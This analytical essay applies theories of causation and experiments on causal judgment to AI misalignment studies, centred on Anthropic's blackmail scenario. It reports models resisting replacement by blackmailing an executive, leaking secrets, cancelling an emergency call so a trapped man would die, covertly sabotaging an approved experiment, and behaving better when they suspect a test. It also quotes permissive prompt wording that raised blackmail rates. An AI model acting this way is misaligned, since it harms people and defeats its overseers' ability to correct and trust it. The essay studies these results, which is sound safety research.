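Differences of interest also don't reduce to different views of what is normal. If the man ate parsnips with every meal on some days and never on others, they would still explain why he felt ill on one day and not on another. Lipton makes the stronger claim that the parsnips would be explanatory even if he ate them with every meal, and that the ulcer would be explanatory even if most people had one. The drought and the lack of reserves would also help to explain the famine if both were normal.

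Other conditions pass all of Hart and Honoré's tests without being causes. Smith drives too fast for a while, slows to a normal speed, and then collides with a truck at an intersection. If he had never sped, he would have reached the intersection at a different moment and missed the truck. The speeding was therefore a but-for condition, it was abnormal, and no later event displaced it under their rules. Yet nobody would say it caused the collision. Hart and Honoré knew of this case and noted that the earlier speeding had not made an accident more likely, but Lipton thinks they should have made that idea central.

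The rule about later acts can also exclude too much. In a case Hart and Honoré discuss, a defendant negligently left an elevator shaft open. A boy who knew the elevator wasn't there pretended to be its operator and invited the plaintiff to step in. Under the rule, the boy's act is the cause and the negligence is excluded. Lipton agrees that the boy deserves the blame, but he would still call the open shaft a cause of the injury, especially if the boy would not otherwise have found a way to do harm.

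Lipton's replacement, the likely difference model, requires two things of a cause:

- **Increased likelihood.** The cause made the effect significantly more likely, though not necessarily very likely.
- **Difference.** The cause marks a difference between the case in which the effect occurred and a contrasting case in which it did not.

To judge likelihood, people have to hold some facts fixed. If they held everything else about Smith's journey fixed, his early speeding would raise the probability of the collision from zero to one. Lipton suggests that people usually take as given everything that happened up to the candidate cause, but only normal developments after it. So they count a tree that fell before the car struck the victim and ignore one that fell afterward. They also count a later abnormal event if the person who acted foresaw it, which explains the two hurricane cases.

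The difference condition explains why interests matter. Many "why" questions contain an unspoken "rather than". The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than last year, and the lack of reserves explains why the famine struck India rather than a country with full granaries. The parsnips explain why the man is ill today rather than yesterday, and the ulcer explains why he is ill rather than his neighbor. In each case, people who name different causes share the same facts and may even agree about what is normal, but they are asking different questions.

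This model suits scenario experiments better than the abnormality principle does. The affair in Anthropic's scenario is at least as abnormal as the threat of replacement, since an AI rarely comes across proof that an executive is cheating on his wife, so abnormality alone is no reason to name the threat first. But the affair was also in the control runs, so it doesn't distinguish those runs from the rest. Someone who asks why the AI chose blackmail rather than another kind of pressure is making a different comparison, and the affair is part of the answer.

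The likelihood condition also rules out factors that change the outcome only through random draws. Changing one trivial word in an email could slightly alter the AI model's probabilities, so that in a particular run the same draws would lead to blackmail with one word but not with the other. The word would then be a but-for condition of the blackmail in that run. But if the overall rate of blackmail is the same with either word, the word is not a cause under the likelihood condition, just as Smith's early speeding is not.

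Lipton admits that his account is unfinished. It does not explain why people choose one contrast rather than another, and it does not yet cover cases in which two factors would each have been enough to produce the effect. But it improves on Hart and Honoré's account by separating whether a condition made a difference from whether it was unusual.

### What the inquirer can control

Collingwood, an Oxford philosopher, based the choice on practical control. In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), he described a sense of "cause" in which the cause of an event, for a given person, is the condition that person can produce or prevent. If a car skids on a bend and overturns, the driver should say that the cause was taking the bend too fast, the local road surveyor that it was the road surface, and the manufacturer that it was the car's design.

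This view fits some explanations of AI misbehavior well. The Anthropic researchers who traced the blackmail to gaps in safety training could change that training. A company that only rents access to a model cannot, so it has more reason to look at its own system prompt and the tools it gives the model.

But Collingwood's view is too narrow as a general account. The Indian peasant can do nothing about the drought and still calls it the cause of the famine. People knew that lightning caused fires long before they could protect their houses from it. Lipton regards Hart and Honoré's account as an advance on theories that identify causes with what people can manipulate or control. Control is better understood as one reason for asking a particular causal question. A person who wants to prevent the next accident will compare what happened with what would have happened if he had acted differently,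 and Lipton's difference condition allows for that comparison.

### Common sense or legal policy?

English judges have often said that they choose causes by common sense. In 1942 Lord Wright said that causation in law is understood as "the man in the street" understands it, not as a scientist or metaphysician would. In *R v Hughes* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered whether an uninsured driver had caused the death of a man who had driven into his vehicle while under the influence of heroin. Two of the judges distinguished conduct that merely "sets the stage for an occurrence" from conduct that common sense regards as bringing it about, and the court found in the uninsured driver's favor.

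The legal scholar Jane Stapleton calls such appeals to common sense "an empty slogan". She and fellow legal scholar Richard Wright are the leading defenders of the view that judges who go beyond necessary conditions are really deciding questions of legal policy, such as what a rule is for and how far liability should extend. In *The Nightmare and the Noble Dream* (2008), Wright describes Hart and Honoré's principles as "allegedly causal" and finds it puzzling that Hart defended them while insisting elsewhere that law and morality have no necessary connection.

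Some legal rules rest openly on policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people defended the New York rule about the first burning house as a way to protect the young railroad industry, whose engines threw off sparks, from ruinous claims. Economists who study law have gone further, proposing to hold liable whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply, whether or not that person caused it.

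Even if policy decides some cases, common sense may still play a part in others. Hart and Honoré themselves accepted that judges also consider policy. Gardner adds that the contrast between causation and policy is partly false, because one long-standing legal policy is to make people answer for what they have caused.

The critics' stronger objection is that Hart and Honoré made claims about how ordinary people think but supported them mainly with their own sense of how people use words. Stapleton suspects that they described how lawyers speak. Summers concedes that the method was flawed, but replies that the critics also rely on their own intuitions, and that experimental psychologists have since found support for both principles. He defends the principles only as a description of how people and judges reason. Even if everyone prefers abnormal conditions when choosing a cause, it does not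 follow that a court, or a researcher reporting on an AI model, should do the same.

### Normal conditions and the causal field

Mackie's causal field limits which conditions can be causes at all, while Hart and Honoré's idea of normal conditions ranks the ones that remain. The two are easy to confuse because both explain why people leave oxygen out when they explain a house fire. Hart and Honoré even write that factors present both in a disaster and in normal functioning "would explain nothing", which is close to Mackie's reason for excluding whatever holds throughout the field. But a condition can be constant without being normal, and vice versa.

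The difference shows up in the blackmail scenario.

| Condition | Varies within the field | Constant throughout the field |
|---|---|---|
| **Abnormal** | The replacement threat, in runs with and without it. It can be a cause, and people tend to name it first. | The affair, in Anthropic's main runs. It cannot be a cause relative to them, however unusual it is. |
| **Normal** | The email tool, if researchers removed it from some runs. It could be a cause, but people would seldom name it first. | The email tool, in Anthropic's main runs. It is background on both accounts. |

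If researchers varied the email tool as well, Mackie would treat the tool and the threat equally as causes. Hart and Honoré's abnormality principle would still favor the threat, because an email assistant normally has an email tool and does not normally read that it will be shut down at five o'clock.

That ranking depends on what people expect of an AI system, and expectations differ. A security engineer who thinks no AI model should send email without human approval would see the unrestricted tool as a departure from good practice, and might well list it ahead of the threat as a cause.

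## How do norms and probabilities affect what people call the cause?

Psychologists and philosophers have tested claims like Hart and Honoré's by giving volunteers short stories and asking what caused the outcome. In most of the stories two factors contribute equally, so if people favor one, it must be because of some other difference, such as which factor broke a rule or was less likely.

### The professor's pen and the speeding driver

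Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published the best-known of these stories in 2008. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both regularly do. One Monday, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. She would have had one if either of them had not taken a pen, yet participants agreed that the professor caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant did.

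Summers quotes the original averages, 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant on a scale from −3 to +3. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, give 5.2 and 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. The original averages would be 6.2 and 2.8 on that scale, so one of the two published figures for the professor is probably a mistake. Judging by its statistics, the study had only 18 participants, but other researchers have found the same effect many times.

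Both groups usually took pens, so the professor stood out only by breaking a rule. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a later version in which only assistants were allowed to take pens, but they never did, while professors always did. Participants still tended to name the professor as the cause, although the assistant was now the one who had done something unusual. When professors in the story were allowed to take pens, people were less inclined to say that Professor Smith caused the problem.

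In *Culpable Causation* (1992), the psychologist Mark Alicke changed a person's motive instead of the rules. He had 174 students read about John, who drives at about 40 mph in a 30-mph zone, hits a car at an intersection and injures its driver. In one version John is hurrying home to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and in the other he is hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine from them. Each story also included another contributing factor: oil on the road, a branch covering the stop sign, or a second driver who ignored a stop sign.

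When the students then named the primary cause of the accident, 69 of the 87 who read about the cocaine (79%) named John, compared with 43 of the 87 who read about the present (49%), although his speed was the same in both versions. They also rated how much he was a cause on a scale from 0 to 10, and the averages were 6.50 with the cocaine and 5.70 with the present. The other driver affected these ratings more than the motive did. John's average was 3.87 when the other driver had ignored a stop sign, and above 7 when the other factor was the oil or the branch.

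### How one factor changes the rating of another

People are also less inclined to call one factor a cause when another factor is abnormal, an effect psychologists call supersession. Icard and colleagues describe experiments from 2015 in which a player flips a coin and rolls two dice. He wins only if the coin lands heads and the dice total is high enough. In one version he needs more than 2, which is almost certain, and in the other more than 11, which takes a double six. In both versions he gets heads and a double six. People were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin flip when he needed the double six, although the coin was equally necessary in both versions.

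Rules have the same effect. In one scenario, a motion detector goes off when two people are in a room, and Suzy and Billy walk in together. People rated Suzy as less of a cause if Billy was not supposed to be there.

Supersession disappears when either factor alone would have been enough for the outcome. If Alex wins with either heads or a high roll, or if one person is enough to set off the detector, the normality of the other factor doesn't affect the causal ratings of the coin or Suzy.

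### Attention, blame or accountability?

Researchers have offered three main explanations for these results.

Hitchcock and Knobe explain these judgments by the alternatives people imagine. In an older experiment, participants read about a Mr. Jones who died on his way home when a drugged teenager ran a red light. Some read that he had left work early, others that he had taken an unusual, scenic route. When they completed a sentence that began "if only", each group tended to undo whatever had been unusual that day. Hitchcock and Knobe think people judge causes in the same way. People imagine the professor obeying the rule, notice that the problem disappears, and call him the cause. The problem would also disappear if the assistant had taken no pen, but people may never imagine that.

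Alicke's explanation is that people want to blame whoever behaved badly, and this desire distorts their judgment of what caused the harm. On his view, people not only decide whom to blame based on who caused the harm, but also judge who caused it based on whom they want to blame.

The third explanation is that people judge correctly but answer a different question. When a question is about a person, they may take "Who caused this?" to mean "Who is accountable for this?" The psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann defend a view of this kind. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, similarly hold that when people call someone a cause, they usually mean something closer to "responsible".

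All three explanations fit the pen story, and Alicke's results don't show which is right either. In his second study, 290 students read about a man who missed a concert after four delays of equal length, and listed ways he could have arrived on time. The students tended to undo the delay that was his own fault. Alicke predicted this, but we would also expect it if people simply find it easier to imagine someone behaving properly.

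To separate the explanations, Hitchcock and Knobe wrote a story in which someone breaks a rule and the outcome is good. A patient gets a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign for it. Hospital policy forbids the drug for this patient's condition, but the doctor signs anyway and the patient recovers. Participants saw the doctor's decision as more of a cause of the recovery than the pharmacist's, even though nobody deserves blame for a recovery.

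Icard and colleagues found stronger evidence that blame isn't the whole explanation. They predicted that violating a norm would make a factor seem less of a cause when either of two factors alone would have been enough to cause the outcome. In each of two experiments, 480 people recruited online read one story and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a particular factor caused the outcome. In the first experiment, the factor was Billy, who either broke or followed a rule. The second used new stories, in which the factor was either likely or unlikely.

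| Experiment | What the outcome needed | Factor's rating if abnormal | Factor's rating if normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rules | Both factors | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Broken rules | Either factor | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Unlikely events | Both factors | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Unlikely events | Either factor | 3.89 | 4.67 |

Abnormality raised a factor's rating when both factors were necessary (abnormal inflation) but lowered it when either was enough (abnormal deflation). Even if Billy deserves little blame for something that would have happened anyway, as defenders of the blame explanation could reply, that would explain a smaller increase in his rating, not a decrease.

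The data also don't rule out that blame plays some part. In one story, Billy's rule-breaking helped to start a car, a good outcome, and inflation was weaker than in the other stories. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to credit wrongdoers with good results, and they accept that more than one process could be involved. The results of the second experiment are also somewhat less secure, because 110 of the 480 participants failed questions about the story and were excluded.

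Cases involving objects test the accountability explanation. In another of Hitchcock and Knobe's stories, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. People said the red wire caused the short circuit, though nobody holds a wire accountable. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose can reply that their claim is about agents. But in AI scenarios, most of the candidate causes, such as a shutdown notice or an email tool, are more like wires than agents.

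For people, though, there is good evidence for the accountability explanation. Summers reports Samland and Waldmann's view that causal judgments may depend on whether the person knew about the rule, intended the outcome or could have foreseen it. An account based only on abnormality does not predict that knowing the rule matters, because someone who breaks a rule unknowingly has still broken it. Kirfel and Lagnado, in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, raised a similar problem for studies of unusual actions, which had often neglected what the people in the stories know. If Billy always does his part and Suzy rarely does hers, Suzy can better foresee what will happen when she acts. In experiments Kirfel and Lagnado published in 2021, people no longer rated the person who acted unusually as more of a cause when that person lacked this advantage.

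Other work since 2020 favors the attention explanation. Norms affect what people expect to cause a future outcome, when there is nothing yet to blame anyone for. They also matter in double prevention, where one person stops another from preventing a harm. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* gives an example in which Mike knocks over a bottle, Jack is about to catch it, and Peter gets in Jack's way. Most people consider Mike more of a cause of the spill than Peter, although both were necessary for it. Removing human approval from an AI model's email tool is similar, since it prevents a reviewer from stopping a message.

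Attention to normal alternatives seems the best general explanation because it accounts for the cases involving wires and good outcomes, as well as the reversal in the table. Judgments about people probably also depend on what they knew and whether they deserve blame.

### Ranking possible worlds

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, and Christopher Hitchcock turned the idea of normal alternatives into a formal theory in 2015. They describe a situation with variables, such as whether the professor takes a pen, and equations that specify how some variables depend on others. A possible world assigns a value to every variable. They then rank these worlds from more to less normal, though some pairs may be unranked.

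To show that a factor was a cause, we need a world in which that factor is different and the effect does not occur. Halpern and Hitchcock call this a witness. In one version of the theory, a witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. In a graded version, one factor is more of a cause than another if its most normal witness ranks higher in normality. In the professor's witness, he obeys the rule and the assistant takes a pen as usual. In the assistant's witness, the assistant gives up a permitted pen while the professor takes a forbidden one. The professor's witness is more normal, so he is more of a cause than the assistant.

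In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, most readers consider a world with the email tool but no shutdown notice more normal than one with the notice but no tool. The theory therefore ranks the notice above the tool as a cause. A security engineer who objects to the unrestricted tool might consider the second world more normal, or be unable to compare the two. If the engineer can't compare them, the theory ranks neither condition above the other.

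*Following the FAD* tested this theory and two related ones against people's answers to several versions of a simple story, and found that none of the three matched the answers. It proposes that the two theories that use normality would do better with ideas about responsibility, in line with Sytsma, Livengood and Rose's view. A ranking also gives only an order, so it doesn't show how large a difference people will see between two causes.

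### A formula for causal strength

Icard and colleagues proposed a measure that produces a number. Suppose someone is deciding how far a factor *C* caused an effect *E*. In their model, the person imagines many versions of the situation, and the more normal *C* is, the more of these versions include it. Each version provides one of two checks:

- **Necessity.** If *C* is absent from the imagined version, would *E* have failed to occur, with everything else as it actually was?
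- **Sufficiency.** If *C* is present, would *E* still occur if the other conditions varied?

The strength of *C* is the share of checks that it passes:

strength of *C* = P(not *C*) × necessity + P(*C*) × sufficiency

P(*C*) here means how normal *C* seems, a blend of how often it happens and how proper it is.

Suppose an AI model misbehaves only if it faces a threat of replacement, with probability *a*, and has an email tool, with probability *b*. The threat's necessity is 1, because the model would not have misbehaved without it. Its sufficiency is *b*, because a threat leads to misbehavior only if the tool is also present. So the threat's score is (1 − *a*) + *ab*, and by the same reasoning the tool's score is (1 − *b*) + *ab*. The table applies these formulas to two readers, using invented probabilities.

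| Reader | Threat (*a*) | Tool (*b*) | Threat's score | Tool's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds threats rare and email tools ordinary | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.9995 | 0.0595 |
| Expects models to face replacement but not to have free use of email | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.995 |

The first reader would call the threat the cause, and the second would choose the tool, even though they agree about how the scenario works and know that removing either condition would have prevented the misbehavior. The threat's score minus the tool's score is always *b* − *a*, so when both conditions are necessary, the less normal one scores higher.

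Now suppose that a threat and a goal conflict are both present, and either alone would have been enough. The threat's necessity is then 0, because the goal conflict would have produced the misbehavior anyway, and its sufficiency is 1, so its score is *a*. If the threat has a probability of 0.01 and the goal conflict 0.2, again invented numbers, they score 0.01 and 0.2. The more normal condition now scores higher, which is the abnormal deflation Icard and colleagues found in their experiments.

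The formula also explains the results with the coin and dice. The probability of heads is 1/2. When Alex needs heads and a roll above 2, which has a probability of 35/36, the coin scores 0.986. When he needs heads and a double six, which has a probability of 1/36, the coin scores 0.514. If either heads or a high enough roll is sufficient, the coin scores 0.5 whatever total he needs.

The model also predicts that a factor's abnormality will matter more if the other factor is abnormal too. If the tool's probability is 0.95, reducing the threat's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the threat's score by only 0.04. If the tool's probability is 0.05, the same change raises it by 0.76. In *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession* (2022), Gill, Kominsky and colleagues tested predictions of this model and reported that people's ratings showed this pattern, both for moral rules and for malfunctioning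 parts.

Icard and colleagues worked out the formula for effects that always follow when the conditions are present, but an AI model does not always resort to blackmail. A natural extension is to multiply sufficiency by the rate of misbehavior when both conditions are present. At a rate of 86%, the threat would score (1 − *a*) + 0.86*ab* and the tool (1 − *b*) + 0.86*ab*. The threat's score minus the tool's is still *b* − *a*, so chance in the model's output would not change which condition people name as the cause.

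The formula gives the threat a higher score the rarer or less proper it seems. An ablation's result, by contrast, does not depend on how common such threats are outside the experiment. Two readers who accept the same ablation results can therefore name different causes if they disagree about how rare or improper the threat is.

### Is the preference for abnormal causes a good one?

Icard and colleagues present their measure as a model of how people judge causes, not as an account of what causal strength really is. Even if it predicted every rating perfectly, the ratings could still be wrong. They also did not directly test whether people imagine alternatives the way the model describes, and the formula could predict the ratings accurately even if people reach them in some other way.

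Hitchcock and Knobe defend the preference. A student who fails a test could truthfully say that she would have passed if she had drunk less the night before, or if a lion had eaten her teacher. Only the first thought is useful to her. In their view, people single out causes because it helps them find something worth changing. Thinking about likely alternatives prepares us for situations we will probably meet again, and thinking about proper behavior directs us to outcomes we want.

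This is a reason to expect the preference to be useful in general, but it can fail in a particular case. Someone who finds the threat of replacement abnormal will name it as the cause of the blackmail and may conclude that the threat needs to change. But a company can hardly promise never to replace an AI model, and it could easily require a person to approve the model's emails instead.

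## Why do the system prompt, tools, model version and sampling settings become background?

A company that uses an AI model as an email agent writes its system prompt, gives it tools and picks a version to run. The company could change any of these more easily than it could promise never to replace the model, but they seldom appear in explanations of the blackmail. A setting can become background because researchers held it constant, because almost every deployed agent has something similar, because the behavior would be impossible without it, or because the researchers' theory of risk leads them to focus on something else.

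Of these reasons, only constancy rules out a setting as a cause, under Mackie's rule that a feature present throughout the causal field cannot be one. A setting that is merely usual is normal in Hart and Honoré's sense, and people rank it lower as a cause without denying that it contributed. Impossibility and a theory of risk are reasons to hold a setting constant. The table gives the main reason each setting became background in Anthropic's blackmail study.

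| Setting | Why it recedes |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Every run had one, as most deployed agents do, and only the goal in it varied in the main comparison. |
| Tool access | Without a way to send email, there would be no blackmail to count. |
| Model version | The researchers were looking for a risk common to AI models in general. |
| Sampling settings | Each result is a rate over 100 runs, which averages over the random draws. |

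### System prompt

In most runs with a goal conflict, one side of the conflict came from a sentence in the system prompt, so the claim that the conflict caused the blackmail is partly a claim about the prompt.

Mackie's rule that a feature can't be both a cause and part of the causal field applies here. If one sentence of the system prompt is part of the cause, the prompt as a whole can't be background, but we can divide it. The goal sentence varies between runs and can be a cause. The name Alex, the job and the request to deliberate are the same in every run, so they belong to the field.

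Anthropic sometimes blurs this division. In its first demonstration, it instructed Claude Sonnet 3.6 to promote American industrial competitiveness, yet it writes that the model's plan to blackmail Kyle "emerged entirely from its own reasoning about its goals". Nobody had told the model to blackmail anyone, but the experimenters had given it the goal it reasoned about.

Anthropic also tested whether the content of the goal mattered. It gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the espionage scenario, with no threat to replace the model. The goals formed four opposing pairs, and the company was always moving toward the opposite of the model's goal.

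| Goal in the system prompt | Leaked | Opposing goal | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual autonomy | 84% | Collective welfare | 18% |
| Global benefit sharing | 60% | American interests | 57% |
| Safe and responsible AI | 26% | Rapid AI deployment | 20% |
| Practical results | 9% | Ethical principles first | 2% |

Anthropic correctly concluded that the behavior did not rely on any specific goal, since the model leaked in at least 2 of 100 runs with each goal. But if the causal field is Claude Opus 4 with some goal conflict, the conflict is constant, and the wording of the goal accounts for the variation in the leak rate, from 2% to 84%.

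In another variant, the researchers assigned the model no goal. The emails announced its replacement and only implied that the company's philosophy differed from the model's in some unnamed way. Claude Opus 4 still leaked the blueprints in some runs, so an assigned goal was not necessary for espionage. It is less clear whether the vague conflict contributed anything. The same model blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs with a threat of replacement and no conflict, so the threat may have been enough here too. To find out, we would need to compare this variant with espionage runs that had the threat but no hint of a conflict.

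Inspect Evals has options for changing other parts of the prompt. One removes the goal from the prompt, so that only the emails imply it. Another gives the model the company's new goal instead of the old one, which could help separate the effect of having a strong goal from the effect of a conflict between goals. A third removes the mention of a "secret scratchpad" that the prompt includes by default. A model might reason differently if its prompt didn't suggest that its reasoning was private.

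The blog post *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* measured the effect of a more permissive prompt on smaller models. It ran Anthropic's blackmail scenario on seven models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It then added either safety instructions or a few permissive lines, including "All strategies are acceptable when pursuing your primary directive".

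| System prompt | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| With safety instructions | 15% | 8% |
| Original | 28% | 18% |
| With permissive lines | 61% | 68% |

The permissive lines raised Ministral's blackmail rate by 50 percentage points. The paper notes that developers often write phrases like "use all tools available" in real system prompts. If so, permissive wording is normal, and people will tend to overlook it as a cause however large its effect. But the added lines went further by explicitly allowing the model to use personal information about stakeholders. The paper acknowledges that this wording is more direct than usual, so the 50 points don't estimate the effect of the common phrases.

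The lines also had almost no effect on three other models. With them, Phi-4 reasoned coherently and mentioned the leverage in 56% of runs, but blackmailed in only 1 of 100. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B never blackmailed, though Llama 3 8B's output became incoherent, so its 0% may reflect a lack of ability.

A new prompt can also change the form of the misbehavior. *Prism*, a paper on an automated research tool, describes how small edits to GPT-4.1's prompt led it to blackmail indirectly, for instance by telling a trusted ally to do it. The standard scorers missed these cases because they counted only emails to the victim that mentioned the leverage. So if a new prompt lowers the measured rate, someone has to read the transcripts to check that the blackmail stopped.

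### Tool access

Alex could send email without human approval in every run. Researchers have a reason to keep the email tool. Without it, the model could not send threats, so the rate of threats would fall to zero, but researchers would learn nothing from this about what the model was willing to do.

But that argument covers only complete removal, and access to a tool can also be restricted. Researchers could keep the tool, tell the model that a person will review each message before it goes out, and still count the threats that the model tries to send. The rate might fall because the model predicts that the reviewer will stop the message. It might also stay the same, in which case the review would protect Kyle without making the model any less likely to try to blackmail him.

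Sending without approval is therefore background in the published runs, where it never varied, but an untested cause in a wider field that includes agents with a reviewer. Both descriptions are consistent with Mackie's rule because they concern different fields. Under the same rule, no one can conclude that the tool had nothing to do with the blackmail just because every run had it. The tool's presence in every run means only that we can't determine its effect from these runs.

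Anthropic's advice shows that it considers the tool relevant. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions, limits on what information a model can see, and caution about strongly instructing a model to pursue a goal. The study tested only the last of these, in its experiments with the goal. The advice about approval is still sound, because a competent reviewer would stop a blackmail email whether or not requiring approval changed the model's behavior.

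The study also treats the model's autonomy as something it could lose. In one variant, the emails announced that the company would restrict the model's autonomy instead of replacing it. Having free use of email now and reading that it will soon end are separate features, and the researchers can vary one while holding the other fixed, so the study isn't treating the same feature in two ways.

A model's tools also affect which harm it does. In a more extreme scenario, Kyle is trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and the model can cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. With both a threat and a goal conflict, Claude Opus 4 cancelled the call in 65% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 94%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did, although it blackmailed in 65% of runs of the blackmail scenario. These comparisons cannot isolate the tool's effect, because the emails and the seriousness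 of the act also changed. But being able to cancel alerts is clearly part of why a model let Kyle die rather than blackmailing him.

Comparing agents with chatbots brings tools out of the background in a different way. Kutasov and colleagues blamed the blackmail on chat-based safety training, which had been adequate while people mostly used the models for chat. That explanation depends on a contrast between settings with and without tools. To test it, they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the chat exercises used in training. The model never needed the tools, but its misbehavior in the test scenarios fell faster. Since they added both together, the result doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

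### Model version

Model version is background in Anthropic's study even though the study varied it by testing 16 models. The researchers wanted to know whether the risk was general, and they treated agreement between models from different companies as evidence that it was, and not a quirk of one developer. For that question, the models are repeated tests of one hypothesis, and their differences matter less than what they share.

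Results from later Claude models make it harder to treat the model version as background. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports a test of about 52,000 prompts from an expanded set of scenarios, half of them run with extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions twice without extended thinking and never with it. Kutasov and colleagues report a rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5. If the causal field consists of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the same scenario, the threat and the goal conflict are constant, so the version accounts for the whole difference between Claude Opus 4's 96% and Claude Opus 4.5's 0%.

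Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has a perfect score, but Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reports an almost perfect rate of good behavior, with a handful of bad cases in which the model may have misunderstood the scenario. Both can be true if those cases came from the other scenarios in the set, which involve attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes.

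A change of model version, like a change of scenario, changes several things at once. Kutasov and colleagues separated some of them by training copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and testing them on blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for crimes. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations lowered the average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised users about their own dilemmas worked equally well.

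These experiments show that better training can prevent the behavior. That doesn't prove that a gap in the training caused it, because training could also prevent a behavior that had some other cause. But Kutasov and colleagues also had evidence against the main alternative, that the company's own training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail. When they ran a smaller version of the safety training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehavior fell slightly and then levelled off. If the training had encouraged the behavior, we would expect the rate to rise.

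Hart and Honoré count an omission as a cause when a normal safeguard is missing, which helps explain why the lack of training with tools and ethical dilemmas was recognized as a cause so late. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, chat-based safety training was its normal practice, so nothing seemed to be missing. Now that the company trains its models with both, the earlier training looks deficient.

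Later models may also score zero partly because they are better at recognizing tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely than earlier models to consider that it was in a test. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the possibility so often that Anthropic withheld its full results as unrepresentative. In the 2025 study, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to judge whether the situation was real before it acted. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it called the situation real and in 6.5% of those where it called it an evaluation. The researchers didn't assign the belief, so the difference doesn't isolate its effect. Whatever inclined the model to blackmail may also have inclined it to call the situation real. But the difference is large enough to make a 0% in a newer model weaker evidence of how that model would behave outside a test.

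Kutasov and colleagues also mention that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were trained on scenarios similar to the tests, while Claude Opus 4.5 was not. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those Sonnet 4.5 was trained on. The two models score nearly the same on the blackmail test, but for different reasons, and Opus 4.5's score is more reassuring.

Researchers also fit scenarios to particular model versions, so they can't always swap in another model and assume the rest of the test is neutral. In a 2026 scenario by Lynch and colleagues, the model works on a fictional research project and objects to an experiment the team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 made one covert change in 20 runs, and ten other models made none in a combined 200 runs. The researchers developed the scenario mainly on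 Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which could help explain Gemini's high rate. But Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the ten models with no covert sabotage, although it openly interfered in eight of its 20 runs. So fitting the scenario to a model wasn't enough to produce covert sabotage, and something about Gemini 3.1 Pro must have contributed.

### Smaller models need both elements

In Anthropic's study, the replacement threat alone was nearly enough for Claude Opus 4. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* ran the same four arms on three smaller models, 100 times each, at a temperature of 1.0.

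| Arm | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict and replacement threat | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Goal conflict alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Replacement threat alone | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results for Gemma and Ministral fit Mackie's formula closely. Neither element has much effect without the other, so each is a necessary part of a set of conditions that sometimes leads to blackmail. The table also gives a blackmail rate for a goal conflict alone, which Anthropic's main results lack, but only for small models.

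The evidence about Llama 3.1 70B is weaker. All three of its blackmails across the two arms occurred with both elements present, and none with the threat alone. If the true rate were the same in both arms, three blackmails would split this way about one time in eight. The sample is too small to show that this model needed both elements to blackmail.

The authors think Gemma held back in the runs without a threat because nothing was urgent. Its reasoning mentioned the affair as possible leverage in 90% of those runs, so it had usually noticed the opportunity. The authors found these mentions with a keyword search, which can't distinguish a plan to use the leverage from a refusal to. Lack of urgency is a plausible explanation, but the promise that the company would not replace the model also removed a reason to act.

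Size doesn't explain the differences between these models either. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed about nine times as often as Llama 3.1 70B, and Ministral 8B blackmailed in 18% of runs while Llama 3 8B, which is the same size, never did. The authors conclude that training matters at least as much as size. Their comparison can't show what in the training matters, because the models differ in many ways.

### Sampling settings

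There is little direct evidence about sampling settings in the blackmail scenario. Anthropic's post gives no temperature. Inspect Evals lets the user choose one, but its published comparison with the original rates doesn't vary the temperature. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* used 1.0 throughout.

A simple calculation shows why the choice could matter. Suppose that a run depends on a single draw between blackmail and a polite email, and that blackmail has a probability of *p* at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of *T*, its probability is

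*p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*))

At a temperature of 0.5, Gemma's 28% would fall to 13%, Ministral's 18% would fall to 5%, and Ministral's 68% with the permissive lines would rise to 82%. The combined effect of the threat and the goal conflict on Gemma would shrink from 28 percentage points to 13, and the effect of the permissive lines on Ministral would grow from 50 points to 77. Real runs involve hundreds of draws, so the rates could change by other amounts or in other directions. The example shows only that the size of a cause's effect can depend on a setting that nobody mentions.

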